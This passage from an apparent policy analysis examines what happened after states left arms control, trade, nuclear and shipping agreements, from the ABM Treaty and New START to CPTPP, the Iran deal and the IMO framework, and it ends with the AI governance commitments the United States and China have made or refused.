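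Putin's speech is also weaker evidence than it looks. He gave it shortly before a presidential election, and four years after Russia's annexation of Crimea had badly damaged relations with the West. Sarmat was a replacement for an ageing Soviet missile, and Soviet engineers had begun work on glide vehicles in the 1980s, while the ABM Treaty was in force. Russia later counted both Sarmat and Avangard under New START. The best evidence for the critics is the nuclear-powered cruise missile and the undersea drone, which Brookings noted in 2018 were not covered by New START. Neither has much purpose for a country with hundreds of long-range missiles, except as insurance against better American defences.

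The loss of START II also matters because it left Russia free to field the Yars, a new land-based missile with several warheads, in about 2010. Such missiles are attractive targets because one attacking warhead can destroy several. But Russia had its own reasons to want them. Boese explained that under START II, Russia would have had to build many expensive single-warhead missiles to keep up with the United States.

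By 2018 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against long-range missiles. The ABM Treaty had allowed 100, but only at one site and not to defend the whole country. The treaty changes that Putin said he would have accepted might therefore have allowed most of what the United States built over the next sixteen years. Russia's real concern was what the United States might build later. That concern is now better founded, because the Trump administration is planning Golden Dome, a missile shield with weapons in space, which the ABM Treaty would have banned.

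The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty was probably one cause of Russia's later weapons, though not the main one. It removed a limit on the future growth of American missile defences, and Russia responded to that prospect slowly and at great expense. The withdrawal did not start an arms race in the 2000s.

### Intermediate-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspections under the treaty ended in 2001.

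In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied any breach and eventually put the missile's range at 480 kilometres, just under the limit. It also alleged that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The inspections had ended long before, so the two sides had no agreed way to settle the facts.

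The Trump administration announced on 1 February 2019 that it was suspending the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and would leave in six months, citing Russia's breach. Putin suspended Russia's participation the next day. The treaty ended on 2 August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a cruise missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

Deployment was slower. Putin offered not to station intermediate-range missiles in Europe if the United States did not, but NATO governments rejected the offer because they believed Russia had already stationed them there. The United States sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines in April 2024. Russia fired a new missile of this class, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro that November, and in August 2025 it dropped its offer.

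### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, limited secrecy rather than weapons by letting its 34 parties photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft at short notice. The United States gave six months' notice in May 2020 and left that November, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border.

European members shared the complaint but stayed, as they were still allowed to fly over Russia. Russia then asked them to guarantee in writing that they would not pass their photographs to the United States. It feared that American allies could keep observing Russia for the United States, which Russia could no longer observe. The European members did not give the assurances it wanted. After the Biden administration decided not to rejoin, Russia gave notice in June 2021 and left in December, thirteen months after the American exit.

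The treaty continues among the other 32 members, but they have lost the flights over Russia that most of them valued most.

### New START from suspension to expiry

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026), each country could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, and at missile bases inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads. The countries also exchanged detailed data twice a year, notified each other when missiles moved, and met in a joint commission.

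Verification broke down before the numerical limits did. Both governments paused inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, arguing that Western sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) records that he cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to defeat Russia in Ukraine. Russia stopped sharing data but said it would respect the limits.

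Russia could have lawfully withdrawn from New START on three months' notice. It suspended the treaty instead, which ended American access to its bases while the United States went on observing the limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded in kind. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists the steps. On 30 March 2023 the United States withheld its six-monthly data. On 1 June it stopped sending notifications about its missiles and launchers, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and ended the exchange of test-flight data. It still kept to the numerical limits, and both countries continued to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

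The evidence suggests that Russia mostly kept its promise to observe New START's numerical limits. The State Department found no large-scale activity above them, but thought Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that this assessment rested on national technical means, a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites. These can reveal a large build-up, but without inspections the United States could not confirm the number of warheads on individual missiles. NTI's *The End of New START* notes that the State Department could not confirm Russian compliance with the warhead limit three years in a row.

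New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had proposed that both countries observe its limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The day the treaty expired, he called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". According to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, his officials' main objections were that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and did not cover China.

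Nothing binding has replaced New START. Russia's foreign minister said on 11 February that his country would keep to the treaty's limits only as long as the United States did. RFE/RL reported that six days later an American official, asked about an informal understanding to observe those limits, replied "I know of no such agreement". By August the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* was reporting that the two governments had no dialogue on the subject. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

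On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen. They declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no arms control negotiations. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

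The United States and Russia can expand their deployed arsenals faster than they could build new missiles, because New START limited deployed warheads but not stored ones. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load up to 800 stored weapons onto bombers, starting within days or weeks. Adding 400 to 500 warheads to submarine missiles would take many months, since each submarine has to return to port. Doubling the 400 warheads on land-based missiles would take even longer. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines and hundreds to its bombers.

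Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned the Senate that Russia might add warheads faster if the United States started a race. In October, eight months after the treaty's limits ended, Balzer (2026) was still arguing in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the administration would be right to add warheads, which suggests that the United States had not yet begun a large expansion.

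### Russia and the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, bans all nuclear explosions. Russia ratified it in 2000, although the US Senate had rejected it the year before. In October 2023 Putin proposed revoking the ratification to mirror the American position, and he signed the law revoking it on 2 November. He said Russia would test only if the United States did so first.

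Russia's 2023 law revoking its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty put it in the same position as the United States, which has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Russia still has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and monitoring stations on its territory continued to operate. But the explanation that Russia was only matching the United States is hard to accept in full, because the American position had been the same for 24 years and Russia had tolerated it. By 2023, Russia was at war in Ukraine and wanted to make its nuclear threats more credible.

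In October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. A week later Putin told his officials to draw up proposals for possible test preparations.

### How quickly the other side matched

| Defection | Reply on paper | Reply in weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty, December 1936 | None needed, as the treaty ended for all parties | Britain laid down two battleships the next day |
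| The United States left the ABM Treaty, June 2002 | Russia dropped START II the next day | Russia fielded a new multi-warhead land missile about eight years later |
| Russia tested a banned missile, by the American account made public in 2014 | The United States gave notice in 2019 | The United States sent a launcher abroad in 2024 |
| The United States left Open Skies, November 2020 | Russia left thirteen months later | Not applicable |
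| Russia suspended New START, February 2023 | The United States withheld data after a month and inspections after three | None, as both said they kept the limits |
| The United States rejected the test ban, 1999 | Russia revoked its ratification 24 years later | Russia promised not to test first |

Replies on paper take little effort, so governments can time them for political effect. Replies in weapons depend on breakout time, the time a state needs to gain a significant advantage once it stops observing a limit. Building a battleship took about four years in the 1930s, and the two-year notice period gave Britain time to have its designs ready. Neither the United States nor Russia could gain a decisive lead within six months of leaving the ABM or INF treaties, so a state could wait and see what a defector did. If breakout took only weeks, a government would have much less time to learn the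 facts and more reason to assume the worst.

Shared limits can also outlast a treaty for a while. Russia's conditional promise to keep to the limits after February 2026 is one example. It may work for as long as each side can observe enough to believe the other is complying, but it has no notice period, so either government can end it without warning.

### When a breach comes first

The US withdrawal from the INF Treaty was arguably a response in kind, because by the American account Russia had secretly violated the treaty first. The United States stayed in for almost five years after publicly accusing Russia, while Russia deployed the missile. It had no good way to force Russia to stop, and staying meant observing a ban that Russia ignored. But leaving made the Russian missile lawful and let Russia blame the United States for ending the treaty.

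The United States handled New START differently. It responded to Russia's breach by withholding the same information Russia was withholding, said it would reverse each step if Russia returned to compliance, and kept to the warhead limits. It could do this because the breach concerned inspections and data, and the limits themselves still seemed to be working. But different presidents made the two decisions, so it is hard to say how much the type of breach mattered.

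A government can use an accusation of breach as a pretext for leaving a treaty. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 2020 that the Trump administration was using its official report on other countries' compliance to justify leaving treaties. The accusation that Russia had breached the INF Treaty was probably sound, since the Obama administration had made it first and NATO allies endorsed it. But concern about China also gave the United States a reason to leave.

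### China and other states outside the limits

The United States justified three of its decisions partly by threats from states outside the treaty in question. In 2001 it cited smaller states with missiles, and in 2019 it cited China, which had never joined the INF Treaty. The head of the US Pacific Command had told Congress in 2017 that more than 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China were a party. The United States cited China again in 2026. According to a Pentagon estimate cited by NTI, China's stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020, to just over 600 warheads, and will reach 1,000 by 2030.

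A limit between two countries becomes less useful to each of them as a third country's arsenal grows. Many American strategists think that 1,550 deployed warheads, which were enough to deter Russia, might not be enough to deter Russia and China together. China replies that its stockpile is still less than a fifth the size of either the American or the Russian one, so those two countries should cut first. Liang reports that on the day after New START expired, China again refused to negotiate. Trump had said in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone, but his officials then asked for talks that included China. Because China refused to join, the United States ended up with no limits on either country.

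China's absence from nuclear arms control treaties is a real problem, but American policy has made it worse. A small arsenal is much more vulnerable to missile defences than a large one. In 2001 Russia could tolerate the end of the ABM Treaty because it had thousands of warheads, whereas China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States. Chinese officials have long cited American missile defences as a reason to expand their arsenal, so the American withdrawal may have affected China, which had no say in the treaty, more than Russia. China may have had other motives, such as its growing wealth and the risk of a war over Taiwan, and its fastest growth in warheads began almost two decades after the withdrawal. The Federation of American Scientists expects that larger American and Russian arsenals would make China even harder to persuade to join a treaty.

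## Agreements that went on without the leading state

An agreement with many members can go on after one of them leaves, unlike a two-party arms control treaty. Since 2017 other governments have tried four times to carry on after the United States left or turned against an arrangement. Two trade arrangements still work, but the Iran nuclear deal has collapsed and a plan to charge ships for their emissions has stalled. The United States mostly left the other members of the trade arrangements alone, but it penalised companies that kept doing business with Iran and threatened governments that supported the shipping plan.

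### The Trans-Pacific Partnership

Twelve Pacific states, including the United States and Japan, signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) in February 2016. It cut tariffs among them and set common rules on matters such as investment, patents and labour. Unless all twelve ratified, it could take effect only once at least six states with 85 per cent of the group's combined GDP had done so. The United States alone had about 60 per cent, so the treaty could not take effect without it, whereas Kyoto's lower threshold had allowed the other states to bring that treaty into force. In January 2017, in his first week in office, President Trump withdrew the United States, which had not yet ratified.

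After the United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), the remaining eleven signatories wrote a short new treaty, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), and signed it in March 2018. It incorporates the text of the TPP but suspends 22 of its provisions. The CPTPP needed only six ratifications and had no GDP threshold, so no single state could block it. It took effect on 30 December 2018.

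The United States had wanted most of the suspended provisions. Global Affairs Canada's *List of Suspended Provisions*, from November 2017, contains twenty, eleven of them on intellectual property. Ministers later added two that apply only to Malaysia and Brunei. Members no longer had to give test data for new medicines five years of protection, or extend copyright from 50 to 70 years after an author's death. New Zealand had expected the copyright extension to cost its consumers $55 million a year, according to its foreign ministry's *CPTPP vs TPP*. The eleven remaining members also narrowed the grounds on which foreign investors could sue governments, but kept the tariff cuts among themselves and nearly all the other rules, including those on state-owned companies, labour and digital trade.

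The suspended provisions remain in the text, and members can restore them only by consensus. BiotechDispatch's *IP provisions 'suspended' but not scrapped* explained that they were on hold in case the United States returned. The members thus made their concessions conditional on American participation, unlike the states that rewrote the seabed mining rules in 1994.

Vietnam and Malaysia had accepted demanding rules in the Trans-Pacific Partnership largely to gain better access to the American market, which they did not get after the United States withdrew. The eleven remaining members still gained from lower tariffs on one another's goods, and they could deny those tariffs to outsiders. This makes a trade agreement much easier to sustain than a climate agreement, because a state that leaves loses the benefits. American farmers soon faced higher tariffs in Japan than their Australian and Canadian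 competitors did. Japan then cut tariffs on American farm goods in a separate deal that took effect in 2020, so the United States recovered part of what it had lost without rejoining.

The CPTPP has grown slowly. Britain joined in 2024, and on 1 September 2026 the agreement took effect between Britain and Canada, the last two members it did not yet apply between, according to Business Quarter's *Britain leads Philippine CPTPP accession talks* (2026). The UK government (2026) puts the twelve members' share of world GDP at about 15 per cent, compared with roughly 40 per cent for the original group with the United States. In November 2026 members agreed to open accession talks with Indonesia, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates. Talks with Uruguay were already under way.

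Costa Rica finished its negotiations in May 2026 but decided not to sign. Four anonymous sources told La Nación, a Costa Rican newspaper, that the government was worried about the 2028 municipal elections because some producers opposed the deal. Their account does not mention the United States.

China has also applied to join the successor to the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), although the Obama administration had promoted the TPP partly as a way to write trade rules before China did. The United States could still influence the outcome through its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, which took effect in 2020. Any of the three can end that agreement on six months' notice if another signs a free trade agreement with a "non-market" country, a category aimed at China. Canada and Mexico would risk this if they voted to admit China.

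### The interim appeal arrangement at the World Trade Organization

When one member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accuses another of breaking its rules, a panel hears the case. The losing side could formerly appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven members and needed three to hear an appeal. Every WTO member had to consent to an appointment. The United States complained that the body exceeded its powers and ignored its deadlines, and from 2017 it blocked all new appointments. By December 2019 too few members remained to hear appeals.

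Because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, a government that loses a case can now appeal "into the void". The panel's ruling does not become binding while the appeal is pending, so the case stays unresolved. Indonesia appealed this way in 2022 after losing a case about its ban on nickel ore exports. The United States remained a WTO member and escaped binding rulings by using a veto that the rules gave it. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* records how long it has blocked appointments.

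In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Article 25 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules already let the parties to a dispute agree to binding arbitration without anyone else's consent, so the United States could not veto the arrangement. Participants promise in advance to send appeals against one another to arbitrators chosen at random from a pool of ten. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the arrangement reached 62 WTO members with 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The EU and its 27 member states count as 28 of the 62 but have a single trade policy.

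Governments have used the arrangement sparingly, and by mid-2025 it had produced two awards. In 2022 arbitrators largely upheld a ruling against Colombia's duties on frozen fries from Europe. In 2025 they decided a case in which the EU objected to Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing in other countries. The arrangement may matter more than the small number of appeals indicates, because a government that cannot appeal into the void has more reason to settle or accept the panel's ruling, but nobody can count the appeals it prevented.

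The interim appeal arrangement among WTO members has not restrained the United States, which did not join it. In January 2023 the American government appealed against rulings that its steel and aluminium tariffs broke WTO rules. The WTO's Appellate Body had no members to hear the appeals, so the states that had won could do nothing further through the WTO. The arrangement did preserve binding rulings in disputes between its participants, which is valuable because they account for most of world trade. The United States objected to the use of WTO money and staff for the arrangement but did not punish states for joining it.

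### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. No government signed or ratified the deal, so it was not binding, but a binding Security Council resolution, number 2231, lifted the UN's sanctions. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, while weapons use about 90 per cent, and to hold no more than 300 kilograms of it. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

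The IAEA reported every few months from early 2016 that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. Iran twice slightly exceeded its allowance of heavy water, a material used in some reactors, but corrected this each time. Trump nevertheless announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, which had no notice period. He objected that important limits would expire after ten to fifteen years, and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups.

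The other governments stayed in the deal, but they could not deliver the trade and investment that Iran had been promised, because the United States brought back its secondary sanctions. These penalise foreign companies that trade with the target country, for example by shutting them out of American banks and markets. The EU's trade in goods with the United States was about thirty times its trade with Iran, so most large companies chose the American market. The oil company Total, the shipping line Maersk and many others left Iran. Iranian oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2018 to a few hundred thousand by the middle of 2019.

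European governments tried to keep trade with Iran going in two ways. The EU forbade its companies to obey the American sanctions, but it could not make a company invest in Iran, and companies could give commercial reasons for leaving. France, Germany and Britain also created INSTEX, a payment channel that avoided sending money to or from Iran. A European company that exported to Iran would be paid by another European company that imported from there, and Iranian companies would settle among themselves in the same way. INSTEX handled only trade in goods that the American sanctions already exempted, such as medicine. It completed one transaction, in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023.

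Iran kept to the limits for a year after the American exit. In May 2019 it announced that it would reduce its compliance every sixty days unless the others protected its oil sales and banking. That July it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and on enrichment. By January 2020 it had declared that it no longer accepted any limit on its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It began enriching to 60 per cent in April 2021. The order of events suggests that the American exit, rather than an earlier plan to cheat, led Iran to abandon the limits. It does not prove that Iran would otherwise have kept to them until they expired. Iran's largest steps also came after other provocations, including the assassination of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist in November 2020 and an explosion at its main enrichment plant in April 2021.

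The Biden administration tried to restore the Iran nuclear deal in 2021 and 2022. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again, which Biden had no power to give. The talks failed to settle this and other disputes.

UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025. Under Resolution 2231, any participant in the nuclear deal could report a serious breach, and the sanctions would come back after thirty days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. The United States had tried to use the procedure in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed and tried to save the deal, used the procedure successfully five years later, and this ended the deal.

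Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended its cooperation with inspectors. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the two sides had signed a memorandum of principles for ending it and that inspections would go ahead. They have not resumed at the bombed sites. In September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China are likely to block any action, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). On 19 November, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Nobody outside Iran could account for its highly enriched uranium,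 some of it close to weapons grade. Iran remains a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The restored sanctions have also proved useful to the United States, the state that left. In September 2026 it kept Iran's nuclear chief from attending an IAEA conference by opposing an exemption from the sanctions (Murphy, 2026, *Iran protests as US prevents its nuclear chief attending IAEA meeting*).

### The shipping-emissions framework

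Shipping produces about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The United States walked out of talks on cutting them at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, but in April 2025 the IMO approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The framework would set two levels of emissions target for ships' fuel. Ships that missed the targets would have to buy "remedial units", at a price depending on how far they fell short, and the money would go into a fund to help developing countries and pay for cleaner fuels.

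The absence of the United States alone would have done little harm to the shipping framework, because the country registers less than 1 per cent of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage. Leaving also would not have exempted American ships that visit members' ports, because the framework would have amended a treaty whose members must apply its rules to visiting ships from non-parties.

The framework was due for formal adoption in October 2025, which required a two-thirds majority of the treaty parties voting. A week beforehand, the American government warned that it was considering measures against countries that supported the framework. These included barring their ships from American ports, charging the ships extra fees, restricting visas for their crews and imposing sanctions on officials who promoted climate policies. On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed postponing the decision for a year.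 The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. China, which had supported the draft in April, voted for the delay, and Greece and Cyprus broke with the rest of the EU by abstaining.

It is hard to say how many votes the threats changed. Oil producers opposed the framework anyway, and some governments that accepted it in April still had doubts about its cost. Postponing a decision is also easier to support than rejecting it. But nearly 80 per cent of the votes cast in April favoured the framework, and six months later fewer than half of those voting wanted to go ahead.

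Most governments still supported the framework in 2026, and it came through talks in September largely intact. In November, several delegations raised a new objection, arguing that the treaty the framework would amend does not allow mandatory payments. The IMO had reserved 4 December for the postponed vote but used the day to extend its ordinary meeting instead, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a vote would make it harder to write the detailed rules the framework needs (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

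Members agreed on an outline for a new text instead. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) found it weaker than the original framework. It would start with a single target path and split it in two at an unspecified later date. Companies that missed their targets could invest in cleaner shipping projects and keep the returns, whereas the original would have made them pay into the fund. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. The next talks are in April 2027.

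The members are therefore making some concessions, but they have not persuaded the United States, which proposes a voluntary reward scheme. The EU already charges for shipping emissions under its own law, so some limits will continue whatever the IMO decides.

### Leaving and penalising

| Arrangement | What the others could gain from each other | American pressure on those who continued | Position in December 2026 |
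|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific Partnership | Lower tariffs, for members only | None for joining, but a risk for Canada and Mexico if China is admitted | In force with twelve members |
| WTO appeal arrangement | Binding rulings in disputes with one another | Objections to its funding | 62 WTO members take part |
| Iran nuclear deal | Limits for the others, trade for Iran | Secondary sanctions on foreign companies | Collapsed |
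| Shipping framework | Lower emissions and common rules | Threats against ships, crews and officials | Not adopted; weaker text under negotiation |

A leading state that leaves an agreement withdraws its own contribution, and if it also penalises the states that remain, they gain less from staying. In the worked example without rivalry, five followers were enough to gain from holding to the agreement after the leader left. If the leader imposes a penalty of 2 on each state that holds, seven are needed. With a penalty of 4, all nine must hold, and with a penalty of 5 no group gains, even though the agreement would do as much good as before.

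The penalties depended on access to American ports, banks and customers, not on the American share of the regulated activity, which was tiny in shipping and in trade with Iran. A state can therefore wreck an agreement in a field where it is not a leading power if the other members or their companies need its market. An AI coalition that formed without the United States would be exposed both to American leadership in AI and to the loss of access to the American market.

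Imposing penalties costs a state money because its own ports and banks lose business, but a threat that works costs it very little. The United States did not have to penalise anyone in October 2025. It probably tolerated the two trade arrangements because they required little of it. The Pacific tariff cuts hurt some American exporters, and the WTO arrangement does not apply to disputes with the United States. But the shipping charge would have applied to American ships, and trade with Iran would have undermined American sanctions. Rules that cover a departed state's companies limit the damage from its exit, but they also give that state a reason to attack the agreement.

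The remaining members have few proven defences against economic coercion. Europe's attempt to shield its companies failed, though a group with a larger share of the target's trade might do better. In November 2026 the Pacific agreement's members set up a platform for cooperating against economic coercion, according to Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026). No member has yet had to use it. They have reason to worry about coercion from China as well as the United States, since China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and coal in 2020.

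## What the leading AI powers have agreed to and refused

No government has accepted a binding international limit on frontier AI, so neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, has had one to withdraw from. The evidence of how they would treat one comes from the texts they have signed or refused and the reasons they gave. Most of the texts they have signed create no obligations, and the United States has refused other non-binding texts.

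| Step | Status in law | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Binding on states that ratify it | Signed, not ratified | Has not signed |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Voluntary | Refused | Signed |
| Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Voluntary | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Vote on the members of the UN scientific panel, February 2026 | The panel only gives advice | Against | In favour |
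| Declaration on responsible military AI, February 2026 | Voluntary | Declined | Declined |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Political commitment | Agreed | Agreed |
| UN mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Legal form undecided | Accepted after opposing a treaty mandate | Accepted |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, produced the first binding treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for example by assessing risks and giving people a way to challenge decisions that affect them. The convention does not limit how capable a model may be or how much compute a developer may use.

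The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU were among those that signed the convention on the first day, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. The Biden administration signed for the United States, and the Trump administration has not sought ratification. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it. It had not taken effect by the end of 2025. China took no part in the negotiations and could join only by invitation once the convention is in force.

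The convention has wide exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still comply with international law, and it does not cover national defence. Research and development is exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A compute cap would apply mainly at this exempt stage, because developers train models before releasing them. Each party may choose whether to apply the convention's duties to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", an option the United States had pressed for.

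Negotiators softened the AI convention partly to bring in the United States, which has so far signed but not ratified it. The same happened with the seabed mining rules in 1994, but the comparison is limited because the AI convention is only two years old and other signatories have also been slow to ratify.

### Declarations at the AI summits

Governments have held summits on AI since November 2023, when 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park in England. The United States and China both signed that summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

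At the Paris summit in February 2025, about sixty states, including China and India, signed a statement calling for AI that is open, inclusive and safe. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government objected instead that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security.

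A year later, in Delhi, the United States endorsed the summit's declaration, as did China and more than eighty other countries. The declaration dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary projects, so the endorsement was a smaller change than it appears. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser and the head of the American delegation, said at the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

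### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Each country supported the other's resolution, and neither was binding.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence on risks and benefits, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can issue binding rules. In the February 2026 vote on the panel's members, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

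The panel cannot force governments to do anything, so the American objection was to the UN having any role at all. A month earlier, Trump had ordered the United States to leave the UN's climate science body, which also only gives advice. American influence over the vote was limited, since its usual allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel and the United States has no veto in the Assembly.

### Military uses of AI

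A separate series of conferences covers "responsible AI in the military domain". The United States and China both endorsed the first text, at The Hague in 2023. The United States also endorsed the next one, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration of twenty principles. They included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The principles are voluntary and fairly mild. They affirm human responsibility for weapons that use AI and encourage testing, risk assessment and a clear chain of command.

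The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said the governments there faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each wants restrictions but fears falling behind adversaries without them. This is the same rivalry as in the worked example, and it reduced support even for a text that would have required very little of its signatories.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have gone on for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that forty-two countries said in September 2025 that the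 resulting draft was good enough to start negotiations, and that more than seventy did by September 2026. The text from the group's final session that month was a sufficient basis for a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

A review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, had to decide whether to start negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for negotiations, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The conference therefore gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument,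 and it put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called the outcome a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The experts have made some progress, moving from listing elements to drafting an instrument. But they must still work by consensus, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), so the states that blocked a treaty this time can do so again in 2028. The United States has also hardened its position, voting for General Assembly resolutions on the subject in 2023 and 2024 but against one in 2025.

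Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the Convention, as other governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. The landmine treaty has lasted for decades without them, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia, which was using mines in Ukraine. A ban on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could lose members in the same way if they felt threatened by a country outside it.

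### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Under Trump, the subject moved to the trade negotiators. China's commerce ministry called an exchange during trade talks in September 2026 the first AI dialogue under the trade negotiation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

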